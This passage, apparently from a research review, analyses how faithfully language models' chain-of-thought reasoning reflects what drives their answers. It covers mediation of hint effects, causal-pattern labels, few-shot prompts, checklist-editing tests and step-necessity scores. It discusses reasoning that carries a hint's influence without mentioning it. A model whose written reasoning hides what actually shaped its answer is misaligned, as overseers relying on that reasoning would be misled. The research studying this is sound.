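The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the mediated effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. They add up to 0.50, but the total effect of the hint is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The remaining 0.30 appears only when the hint and the reasoning it produced are both present, perhaps because each makes the other more convincing.

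Some definitions assign this remainder to the mediated effect. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a survey that applies the method to a network's internal values, describes the indirect (mediated) effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. On that definition, the mediated effect in the table is 0.60, twice as large. Two studies could therefore report very different mediated shares for the same model even if all their measurements agree.

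Zaman and Srivastava's examples show that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. In one, the reasoning treated an electrical path as a physical path that had to stay clear, which made the hinted answer seem to fit. In another, the reasoning left out options that had appeared when there was no hint.

Which effect was larger depended on the form of the hint. When a metadata tag in the prompt revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. When the only clue was a black square beside the suggested option, and earlier examples had the same square beside their correct options, the mediated effect was generally larger. Results from one kind of hint are therefore a poor basis for assigning a model one fixed pattern.

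In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the mediated effect of the metadata hint was instead negative on both question sets, so the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. The direct and mediated effects can therefore offset each other, and a small total effect doesn't establish that both are small.

Some of these estimates rest on few cases. With the black squares, the two smallest models switched to the hinted option in only 27 to 95 cases per test, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in only six cases on one set of science questions.

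### Arrows that depend on sample size

In the GPT-3.5 results, a biased instruction had an effect of −0.017 on ProofWriter and −0.025 on FOLIO, but only the smaller effect was significant. ProofWriter has 600 items, so −0.017 is a net loss of ten correct answers, which can reach the 1% cutoff in McNemar's test if almost all the changes go the same way. FOLIO has 204 items, so −0.025 is a net loss of five. Even if only five answers changed, all in the same direction, a split that uneven would have a 1 in 16 probability of occurring by chance, so a net loss of five could not have met the 1% cutoff for an arrow.

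The exact version of the test needs at least eight changes, all in one direction, to detect an effect. Eight is 1.3% of the examples in ProofWriter but 3.9% in FOLIO, so FOLIO's missing arrow is weak evidence that the instruction had no direct effect. Bao and colleagues also had no perfect reasoning for FOLIO, so they couldn't test the instruction alongside it, as they did in ProofWriter. There, biasing the instruction lowered accuracy by 0.132 with perfect reasoning and by 0.017 with the model's own reasoning. The same test on FOLIO might have changed its causal chain to a full connection.

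Low accuracy can cause the same problem. Llama2-7B-Chat got one of 500 multiplications right, so damage could lower its accuracy by at most 0.002. The resulting label, isolation, mostly reflects that the model couldn't multiply. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by keeping only items the model answered correctly before a step was corrupted. But the model is also most likely to answer those items correctly without its reasoning, so a low score on them may not hold for harder ones.

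### Shortcuts from the question

Bao and colleagues never change the question, so a causal chain in their results can hide a shortcut from the question to the answer. For example, a model might follow its steps on most questions and answer the rest from its own internal estimate. Damaging the steps would lower its accuracy, and if hints had no effect, the model would still get the ideal label, a causal chain.

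This matters for prompting because an instruction such as "rely on your working" might weaken the influence of hints but not of the question. The labels would improve, but the question would still partly influence the answer directly, rather than through the reasoning.

### Errors that a model corrects

An error planted in a model's reasoning leaves the answer unchanged if the model ignores the reasoning, but also if the model reads it, notices the error and corrects it. A test based only on the final answer can't distinguish these two cases.

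GPT-4's results on GSM8K look more like repair. Damaged reasoning lowered its accuracy by only 0.016, from 0.948, while correct reasoning raised it to 1.000, with 26 more problems answered correctly. GPT-4 may have worked through the correct solution or copied its last number, but either way its answer depended on the text when the text was right. The simplest explanation for the small drop is that GPT-4 usually detected when the numbers no longer fitted the question.

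Some models will repair errors more often than others. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on errors in their reasoning. The models recovered less than 40% of the time, even when shown where the error was. If the answer of a model like these doesn't change, it is less likely that the model repaired the error. More capable models probably repair more errors, so they may look less dependent on their reasoning partly because they check it better.

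Reading what the model writes after a planted error would help detect repairs, since they often leave a visible correction. Another option is to sample new reasoning from the model instead of editing the old text, so that there is no artificial error for it to notice.

### Different labels from the same runs

Bao and colleagues' 2024 paper and Fu and colleagues' 2025 paper, which share several authors, assign patterns to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on the same six tasks, but the assigned patterns differ for seven of the 24 model-task pairs.

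| Model | Task | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | Causal chain | Isolation |
| GPT-4 | ProofWriter | Full connection | Causal chain |
| Llama2-70B | Addition | Full connection | Causal chain |
| Llama2-70B | Multiplication | Full connection | Isolation |
| Llama2-70B | GSM8K | Full connection | Isolation |
| Llama2-70B | ProofWriter | Full connection | Causal chain |
| Llama2-7B | ProofWriter | Full connection | Common cause |

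The two papers use the same models but different rules for drawing arrows. GPT-4's accuracies before and after each intervention are identical in both, so Fu and colleagues evidently reused the earlier runs. In 2024, a significant result in any test was enough to draw an arrow. The 2025 rule counted only falls in accuracy under damaged reasoning or biased instructions, and left out the tests with perfect reasoning. Applying the new rule to the old figures produces all seven changes.

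GPT-4 on GSM8K moved from the ideal pattern to the one that Fu and colleagues interpret as memorised answers. The 2024 link from its reasoning to its answer was based only on the gain from perfect reasoning, which the new rule does not count. That gain was 26 extra problems solved, which makes the "memorised" interpretation hard to defend.

Llama2-70B on Addition moved in the other direction, from full connection to the ideal causal chain. But when the model was given perfect working, a biased instruction cut its accuracy from 33% to 3%, a large direct effect on the answer that the 2025 label omits.

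In Multiplication, a biased instruction lowers GPT-3.5's accuracy by 0.042, which the 2024 results don't mark as significant. The 2025 paper divides the same loss by the starting accuracy, reports it as a relative effect of 9.3%, and marks it as significant. If the 2024 result is right, the new rule should also have changed this label from a full connection to a causal chain, but the label stayed the same.

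The 2025 rule treats tasks more evenly, because every task went through the same tests. The 2024 rule uses more of the available evidence but gives some tasks more chances to gain an arrow. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but changing the rule alone can relabel seven pairs out of 24. A relabelled task is therefore weak evidence that a new prompt has changed the model's behaviour, and the underlying effects, measured in the same way under both prompts, are much better evidence. This matters for Bao and colleagues' later comparison of prompts with and without worked examples.

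### When a faithfulness score tracks accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which takes less compute. They treated frequent agreement as a sign that the reasoning came after the fact. On most tasks, agreement was lowest for the 13-billion-parameter model and higher for larger ones, which suggested that the most capable models had the least faithful reasoning.

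But two correct answers to the same question must agree. The large model was 96% accurate on the easiest science test both with and without reasoning, so both answers were right on at least 92% of the questions, and reasoning could have changed the answer on at most 8%. This accuracy largely guaranteed the low score on that test, however the model used its reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often favour one letter in multiple-choice questions. A model that always answers A will agree with itself perfectly, with or without reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning, and divided the original score by how often the model picked the same letter:

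$$\text{Normalised score} = \frac{\text{share of same answers with and without reasoning}}{\text{share of same letters after shuffling}}$$

After this correction, the scores of many weak models fell, and accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% for the original score. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the rate at which answers change is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. They also rejected the inference that a more accurate model must reason less faithfully.

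Some of that correlation may come from the correction itself. A model that always picks A gets a normalised score of 1/1, or 1. A capable model picks by content, so when the four options are shuffled, it chooses the same letter only about a quarter of the time. If its answers with and without reasoning agree on 90% of questions, its score is 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. More accurate models tend to have smaller denominators, which raises their scores whether or not they use their reasoning.

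Tests that edit the reasoning are less prone to this problem, because the edited text can support an answer the model wouldn't give unaided. GPT-4 got 86% of the three-digit multiplications right with its own working and 4% with damaged working, so the test found a strong link despite the model's high accuracy.

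## Few-shot examples

Bao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether worked examples change the causal pattern. They put zero, two, four or eight randomly chosen examples before each question and ran the same interventions on the reasoning and the instruction under each prompt. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

| Examples in the prompt | Reasoning-to-answer effect | Instruction-to-answer effect | Accuracy |
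|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.208 | 0.122 | 0.572 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.598 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.049 | 0.580 |
| 8 | 0.229 | 0.065 | 0.592 |

Each effect is the size of the change in accuracy, whether a rise or a fall, averaged across the six tasks. With examples, the answer seems to depend somewhat more on the reasoning and about half as much on the instruction as it does without them, while accuracy rises by one to three points. Bao and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen the causal structure. Using more than two examples did not further increase the effect of the reasoning on the answer.

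### Six tasks that moved in different directions

Fu and colleagues reanalysed the same runs in 2025 with their stricter rule, which counts only losses of accuracy. Judging by the resulting labels, the six tasks had little in common.

| Task | No examples | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Common cause | Common cause | Isolation | Isolation |
| Multiplication | Full connection | Causal chain | Causal chain | Causal chain |
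| GSM8K | Causal chain | Causal chain | Causal chain | Causal chain |
| ProofWriter | Full connection | Full connection | Full connection | Full connection |
| FOLIO | Causal chain | Full connection | Full connection | Full connection |
| LogiQA | Full connection | Causal chain | Isolation | Causal chain |
| Number of causal chains | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Under the 2024 rule, the number of causal chains is 2, 2, 1 and 2, so examples bring no gain at all.

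Multiplication is the only task that moves to a causal chain and stays there, and even this move is doubtful. Its starting label depends on a 0.042 loss of accuracy that only the 2025 paper marks as significant. If that loss is not counted as significant, Multiplication starts as a causal chain, and the totals become 3, 3, 2 and 3.

The causal-chain label also omits an influence of the prompt. When the prompt contained examples, adding a wrong suggestion to the instruction raised accuracy on Multiplication by 0.058 to 0.076, and every increase was significant. The 2025 rule counts such gains as zero. The suggestion was the correct product with one digit changed, so the model may have used it to get the other digits right. That would be a direct effect, which a causal chain does not include.

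Examples did raise GPT-3.5's starting accuracy on multiplication, from 0.454 to between 0.634 and 0.672. But giving it correct working without any examples had nearly the same effect, raising accuracy to 0.638, and damaged working reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero under every prompt. This looks like the invented times-table case, where the working improves but the answer depends on it as much as before. The examples may have mostly improved the layout of the working, because 89% of the model's working was already correct without them and its usual mistake was in the final sum.

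On FOLIO, the wrong suggestion reduced the model's correct answers by a net 5 out of 204 without examples, and by 18, 25 and 31 with two, four and eight examples. As the previous section explained, the missing arrow without examples was weak evidence of no effect, but the effect grew too much for the significance cutoff alone to explain the change.

LogiQA's label changes back and forth because its effects are small. Damaged reasoning caused a net loss of 24, 26, 13 and 21 answers out of 600. The loss of 13 was not significant and the loss of 21 was, so a difference of eight answers changed the label from isolation to a causal chain. The wrong suggestion lost influence on this task. The net loss it caused fell from 28 answers to 6, 1 and 5, which is a small but fairly clean sign of a weaker direct effect.

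Addition changed most. The wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 0.782 to 0.228 without examples, but only from 0.638 to 0.526 with two examples. Accuracy started lower with the examples, but the suggestion also had much less effect, since the model got more than twice as many sums right as it did when given the suggestion without examples.

However, the examples did not make the answer follow from the written working. With two examples, perfect working lowered accuracy to 0.510 and damaged working raised it to 0.700. The 2024 averages ignore the direction of an effect, so these results count as a stronger link from reasoning to answer, 0.095 instead of 0.016. With four and eight examples, starting accuracy fell to 0.354 and 0.414, and the 2025 label was isolation. The examples had weakened the influence of the suggestion, but the model had also become much worse at adding.

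### The averages without Addition

Addition is also responsible for the fall in the average instruction-to-answer effect.

| Task | No examples | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.408 | 0.104 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Multiplication | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| GSM8K | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ProofWriter | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.118 | 0.181 |
| FOLIO | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.064 | 0.089 |
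| LogiQA | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Mean of all six | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.069 |
| Mean without Addition | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.064 |

On the other five tasks, the instruction's average effect rises from 0.037 without examples to 0.064 with eight examples.

The six-task means differ from the published averages because Bao and colleagues average within each type of test first, which gives extra weight to the four tasks with perfect reasoning. Their weighting leads to the same conclusion, with averages of 0.048, 0.051, 0.052 and 0.074 when Addition is excluded. Fu and colleagues' relative effects also rise, from 5.3% to 7.5%, 6.7% and 11.9%.

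The Addition result is real, but it can't support a general claim that examples weaken the direct link from instruction to answer, because GPT-3.5 needed written steps less on Addition than on any other task tested.

The other half of the finding is better supported, because the mean reasoning-to-answer effect still rises without Addition, from 0.224 to 0.279, 0.268 and 0.265. Nearly all of the increase comes from the two deductive tasks, ProofWriter and FOLIO. GSM8K started at 0.491 and had almost no room to rise, since the effect is the average of the gain from perfect reasoning and the loss from damaged reasoning, and that average can't exceed 0.5.

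On ProofWriter, damaged reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.093 without examples and by between 0.232 and 0.272 with them. But the damaged text differed between prompts because the model wrote new reasoning under each one. If examples made the reasoning shorter or moved its conclusion to the end, negating the last third would do more harm even if the model used its reasoning as before. The perfect reasoning came from the dataset, so it offers a fairer comparison, and its benefit hardly changed across prompts (0.257, 0.263, 0.270 and 0.262).

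Wrong suggestions also did more harm with examples on these two tasks. When GPT-3.5 had perfect reasoning for a ProofWriter problem, a wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy from 0.782 to 0.650 without examples and from 0.838 to 0.445 with eight. Both arrows into the answer apparently became stronger, so the structure stayed fully connected and did not move toward a causal chain. Examples may have made the model more likely to accept whatever text it had without checking it against its own solution. That would explain why damaged steps and wrong suggestions both did more harm, but these experiments can't confirm it.

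Fu and colleagues describe the effects of examples on causal structure as "limited". This description fits the figures better than the 2024 abstract's claim that examples strengthen the structure.

### Choosing examples for their faithfulness

Random examples may include reasoning that contributed little to the answer. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by selecting examples in which the reasoning seemed to produce the answer. They scored each reasoning text with a version of the truncation test that tracks the probability of the final answer. As before, a higher score means the model needs more of its steps to reach that answer.

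They compared four ways of choosing examples from a model's own solutions.

| Strategy | Solution kept for each question | Examples chosen from these |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic uniform | The single most predictable output | At random |
| Deterministic faithful | The single most predictable output | Highest faithfulness scores |
| Stochastic uniform | The most faithful of ten varied outputs | At random |
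| Stochastic faithful | The most faithful of ten varied outputs | Highest faithfulness scores |

They also ran each strategy with only correctly answered examples, which makes eight variants in all. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Ley and colleagues report that almost every strategy improved faithfulness over a prompt without examples, often with some loss of accuracy. The gains were small. On AQuA, GPT-4 scored 0.49 without examples and between 0.48 and 0.52 with them. GPT-3.5's best result on LogiQA was 0.47, up from 0.40, while Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.25 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.23 without examples. Of the 72 comparisons with the no-example prompt, 12 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about four expected by chance alone.

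Half of those twelve came from GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where the loss of accuracy is also clearest. The best strategy there raised the score from 0.04 to 0.11, while accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.82. GPT-4 could answer these questions without reasoning, so it could hardly score well. If the examples made it less sure of its first guess, its score would rise and its accuracy would fall, even if it used the reasoning no better. Elsewhere the trade-off is much less regular. Accuracy was below the no-example figure in only 22 of the 72 comparisons, and GPT-3.5 became more accurate on TruthfulQA with all eight strategies.

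The tables also give little support to the claim that faithful examples worked better than random ones. Across the three models and three tasks, choosing the highest-scoring examples beat choosing at random in six of 18 direct comparisons, lost in eight and tied in four. (These counts leave out the variants restricted to correct answers.)

Ley and colleagues also used a more informative baseline, in which the examples contained only questions and correct answers. Only five of 72 comparisons with this baseline were significant, and in two of those five the examples with reasoning led to the lower score. The faithfulness of the examples' reasoning therefore probably didn't cause whatever small gain they brought. Ley and colleagues conclude that the improvements fail to generalise across tasks.

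### Examples whose reasoning is wrong

If a model learns from examples how an answer should follow from its reasoning, examples with invalid reasoning should make it perform worse. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote such examples by hand. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6, also getting 39.

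On 800 GSM8K problems, OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-002 had an accuracy of 15.4% when the examples gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid reasoning and 39.5% when they included invalid reasoning. The invalid examples therefore produced 73% of the gain that the valid ones did. The model solved 196 problems with only one of the two kinds of reasoning, and in 62 of those cases it was the invalid kind.

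When the model's answer was right, its steps were almost always valid and logically led to that answer, even though the answer did not follow from the steps in any example it had been given. This suggests that the model had learned to connect reasoning and answer in training, and that the examples only prompted it to write reasoning. Wang, Min and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about reasoning skill. But they judged the steps only by reading them, which can't establish that the answer came from the steps.

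The model did imitate other features of the examples. When the example reasoning used numbers and subjects unrelated to the example question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning at all. Of 20 outputs that the researchers checked, 15 were off topic, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. Scrambling the order of the steps lowered accuracy to 23.1%. So the examples strongly affected the reasoning text, but the model picked up their form, such as staying on the question and putting steps in order, much more than their logic.

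Critics objected that the early findings about invalid reasoning came from a few easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* by testing Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because earlier language models did worse on them than people did. They gave Codex three examples per task. One invalid example reduced "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. Averaged over all the tasks, Codex did nearly as well with invalid reasoning in the examples as with valid reasoning, and better than with answers alone, though the order varied considerably from task to task.

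While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published examples for at least three tasks already contained errors. In one solution, which multiplied −41 by −3, the −41 became −61 partway through, yet the answer was still 123, the correct product of the original numbers. Earlier researchers had used this prompt to measure the benefits of "valid" reasoning, and nobody seems to have noticed the error from the results.

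Both experiments kept the final answers in the examples correct, so they tested only the effect of broken reasoning. Their results fit the view that examples prompt the model to write in a way it already can. Both measured accuracy without editing the model's own reasoning, so they don't show how much its answer depends on that reasoning.

### Models from 2024 and 2025

For newer models, examples often don't raise accuracy. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models, including the Qwen2.5 family, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They found a fault in the usual scoring of GSM8K. The prompt told models to put the answer in a box, but the scoring program took the last number in the output. Examples ending in "So the answer is" led models to finish with the answer, so prompts with examples scored higher. When the program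 read the boxed answer instead, the prompt without examples scored highest.

Better examples made little difference. Solutions written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, usually beat the traditional examples but improved accuracy at most slightly over using no examples. In most settings, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, barely reduced accuracy. Older or weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B gained from examples even under the corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned these reasoning patterns in training. If so, Bao and colleagues' results may not apply even to ordinary chat models released a year or two later.

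Cheng and colleagues also say that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but one of their own results suggests otherwise. LLaMA3.1-8B had almost identical accuracy on GSM8K with no examples and with eight, but it got different questions wrong. It missed 91 questions under both prompts, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. The examples therefore changed whether the answer was right on 183 of 1,319 questions, though any change of wording might have had a similar effect.

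Examples can substantially lower the accuracy of reasoning models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five open models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. For each question, they retrieved closely related problems with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to use as examples. One example lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA, three examples lowered accuracy by 4–8%. The distilled models had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses.

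In one failure, the question was about seatings in which nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The example used a rule about adjacent pairs, and the model applied a much stricter condition than the question required, excluding every seating with two people side by side. Wang, Liang and colleagues also describe models copying steps nearly word for word from examples that only looked similar.

Examples could affect an answer by changing the model's reasoning or by changing the answer it gives after that reasoning. To prevent the second effect, the researchers then let the model reason with one example in the prompt, removed the example, and had the model answer from the question and the reasoning alone. Accuracy rose on both benchmarks but stayed below the level without examples.

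This tests the examples' direct effect more closely than Bao and colleagues' experiment, which altered the instruction around the examples. The recovery suggests the example was influencing the answer directly, even after a long stretch of reasoning, and the remaining loss suggests it had also made the reasoning worse. In the causal graph, the example added a direct arrow into the answer, which a causal chain does not allow. Removing a long worked solution also shortens the input, which may help by itself. Replacing the example with unrelated text of the same length would show how much the shorter input helps.

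Fu and colleagues left reasoning models out of their few-shot comparison because DeepSeek advises against using few-shot prompts with such models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tested changes to the instruction, not examples, on the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. So most of the evidence that examples make answers depend more on written reasoning still comes from GPT-3.5 on two logic tasks.

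## Instructions to rely on the reasoning or report influences

An instruction can state how a model should use its reasoning, which worked examples can only suggest. Some instructions tell the model to base its answer on the steps it has written, and others ask it to report anything in the prompt that influenced it. Researchers have tested both kinds on much newer models than GPT-3.5.

### A checklist that fixes the answer

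When researchers edit a model's ordinary written reasoning, it is often unclear which answer should follow. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the model's intermediate text. In one task, the model grades a student's answer to a chemistry question. It marks each of six to eight criteria True or False, and the prompt defines the grade as the number marked True. The researchers then edit the marks, leave the question and the student's answer in the prompt, and have the model write a new grade immediately after the edited checklist.

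One question required students to explain why each further electron takes more energy to remove from silicon. Qwen-3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, marked seven of eight criteria True for one student and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the mark for explaining how potential energy relates to ionisation energy from True to False. With six criteria now marked True, the model gave a grade of 6.

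For another student, the model marked four criteria True but gave a grade of 6. When Somov and colleagues replaced this checklist with the correct one, which had two criteria marked True, the model gave a 2. By the counting rule, the grade was inconsistent with the checklist before the edit and consistent after it, though they describe the original checklist as supporting a 6.

Somov and colleagues score both kinds of consistency. Let $m_i$ be the checklist the model wrote for item i, $y_i$ its answer, $m_i^*$ the edited checklist, $y_i^*$ the answer after the edit, and C the rule that turns a checklist into an answer. Then

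$$F_{\text{before}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C(m_i) = y_i]$$

$$F_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C(m_i) = y_i \text{ and } C(m_i^*) = y_i^*]$$

where the bold 1 counts an item if the condition in brackets holds. The silicon answer that went from 7 to 6 counts toward both scores, and the one that went from 6 to 2 counts toward neither. A high score before the edit doesn't show that the answer came from the checklist, because the model could have worked out both from the student's answer. The strict score is better evidence, since the edited checklist calls for an answer that the rest of the prompt doesn't support.

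The other tasks work the same way. In fact checking (178 claims), the model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict of Supported or Refuted. In table checking, it writes a query that tests a statement against a table, and in code prediction it writes out a program's variables line by line before giving the output.

With the ordinary prompt, the strict scores of 12 open models averaged 18 to 24 points below their scores before the edit on every task except table checking, where both scores were low. Not all of this gap is a fault, because the ordinary prompt has no instruction to follow the checklist when it conflicts with the student's answer. In the silicon example, the student had explained the relationship, so a model that noticed the wrong mark and ignored it would have graded the student correctly.

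### Calling the checklist the ultimate truth

Somov and colleagues therefore tried two additions to the prompt. The detailed instruction warns the model that someone may have altered the checklist and tells it to follow the checklist over the original material if the two conflict. The strongest instruction calls the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", ranks it above common sense and world knowledge, and tells the model that only compliance with it matters.

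The table gives the strict scores of two models under each prompt, and after a form of training described below.

| Model | Task | Ordinary prompt | Detailed | Strongest | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | Chemistry grading | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Fact checking | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Table checking | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Code prediction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
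| Llama-3.1 8B | Chemistry grading | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Fact checking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Table checking | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Code prediction | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The instructions helped Qwen with chemistry and Llama with fact checking, and hurt each model on the other's best task.

Even in chemistry, where Qwen's strict score rose by 0.11, the instruction mostly made the model's grades agree with its own unedited checklists, perhaps because Qwen counted the marks more carefully. Its score before the edit also rose by 0.11, from 0.63 to 0.74. Of the answers that were consistent before the edit, 83% stayed consistent after it with the ordinary prompt and 85% with the strongest one (the strict score divided by the score before the edit).

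In Qwen's fact checking, the strict score fell by a third, but the share of verdicts that matched the model's own checklist before any edit also fell, from 72% to 44%. The same calculation shows that, among the verdicts that did match, the share that followed the edit rose slightly, from 43% to 48%. For Llama, this second share fell from 77% to 61% in chemistry and rose from 51% to 61% in fact checking.

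These two models are not representative of the other ten. The strongest instruction raised the strict score of nine of the 12 models in chemistry and eight in fact checking, where some of the largest gains came from bigger models.

| Model | Before the edit, ordinary → strongest | Strict, ordinary → strongest | Share of consistent answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.46 → 0.65 | 53% → 73% |
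| Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 59% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.59 → 0.75 | 73% → 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.45 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.01 | Too few to compare |

Qwen-3 32B is the clearest case so far of a prompt making an answer depend more on intermediate text. With the instruction, about 46 more of the 178 verdicts met the strict test. Better counting can't explain the gain, because the model's consistency before the edit hardly changed. For this model and task, the instruction strengthened the checklist's causal effect on the verdict without changing the weights.

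The strongest instruction also made the model less accurate. Qwen-3 32B judged 85% of the claims correctly with no checklist, 72% with a checklist and the ordinary prompt, and 58% with a checklist and the strongest instruction. The verdicts matched the unedited checklists about as often under both prompts, so the checklists probably got worse. The effect didn't carry over to chemistry, where the same instruction lowered the model's strict score from 0.75 to 0.70.

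Qwen3-235B showed the opposite pattern. Its strict score in chemistry rose from 0.70 to 0.86, but its fact-checking accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would score far above zero, so the model probably stopped giving verdicts in the required format.

Somov and colleagues conclude that stronger instructions don't reliably make a model follow the edited text, and these results support that. They also say that the strongest wording adds little beyond the detailed wording. That holds in chemistry but not for the larger models in fact checking, where Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.50 to 0.59 with the detailed wording and to 0.76 with the strongest.

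Fact checking may be harder to control because the models can often reach the verdict without the checklist. Without one, they judged 82% of claims correctly on average, compared with 27% of chemistry grades. The chemistry prompt also includes the counting rule, while in fact checking the models must give a verdict "based on the filled checklist" and infer from examples how the answers combine. Some failures may therefore come from misapplying the rule, and the gap does shrink sharply when an outside program applies it.

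Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. But the researchers could correct a checklist only if the model had got it wrong, and those items were probably harder, so the difference may come from the difficulty of the items rather than the kind of edit.

### Training a model to follow the edits

Somov and colleagues also trained the two 8-billion-parameter models with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred response followed the edited text, and the rejected one kept the original answer.

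Training beat the best of the three prompts in six of the eight rows of the first table, and both exceptions are in fact checking. On that task, training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its score before the edit from 0.72 to 0.93, but its strict score fell from 0.31 to 0.29. On 64% of the claims, the model's verdict agreed with the original checklist but not with the edited one. Training rewarded the model for following edits, but mainly made it better at the task.

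In chemistry, training gave Qwen its highest strict score, 0.73, but most of that gain also came from consistency before the edit, which reached 0.86. Of the consistent answers, 85% followed the edit, the same share as with the strongest instruction. Training raised this share from 68% to 79% on tables and from 55% to 62% on code.

Llama's gain on code, from 0.22 to 0.34, is uncertain because the standard deviation across three training runs was 0.14. Somov and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to trouble with the output format.

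Training is the more dependable method at this size, though it doesn't always work. Somov and colleagues didn't train the larger models, so it's unclear whether training would work better than the strongest instruction for Qwen-3 32B.

### Asking for steps that matter

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* goes further and concludes that faithfulness is a property of the model, not the prompt. Its test, which needs no fixed rule, removes one sentence of the model's reasoning at a time, gives the model the rest, and checks whether the answer changes. Step necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that are each enough on their own for the model to reach the same answer.

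Suppose a model writes six steps about a review. If removing either of two steps changes the answer, necessity is 2/6, or 33%. If one step alone gives the original answer, sufficiency is 1/6, or 17%. The study combines the two as

$$\text{Necessity} \times (1 - \text{Sufficiency}) = 0.33 \times 0.83 \approx 0.28$$

A reasoning text scores high if the model needs many of its steps and no single step is enough. Low necessity can also mean that the steps repeat one another, so removing one makes no difference.

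The study tried two new prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2, which had to decide whether each of 100 reviews was positive or negative.

| Added request | Necessity, standard prompt | Necessity, new prompt | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why each step is necessary and what would change without it | 14.1% | 15.4% | Steps per answer rose from 12.3 to 17.6, and sufficiency fell from 96% to 89% |
| Break down the key signs of sentiment one by one | 11.9% | 20.6% | Accuracy fell from 95% to 76% |

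The study interprets the first row to mean that the model wrote about the importance of its steps without making them important. That is a fair description of a 1.3-point change, which could easily be noise, because the standard prompt itself gave 14.1% in one comparison, 11.9% in the other and 10.8% in a larger run of 500 reviews.

The percentages understate the difference in the number of necessary steps. At 12.3 steps and 14.1% necessity, an average answer has about 1.7 necessary steps. At 17.6 steps and 15.4%, it has about 2.7. The longer reasoning also contained more unnecessary steps, which held the percentage down.

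The result for the one-by-one request fits the conclusion less well. Necessity rose by 8.7 points, more than the 5 points the study allows for ordinary variation between prompts. It reached 20.6%, just above the 20% threshold the study uses elsewhere to count a model's steps as mattering.
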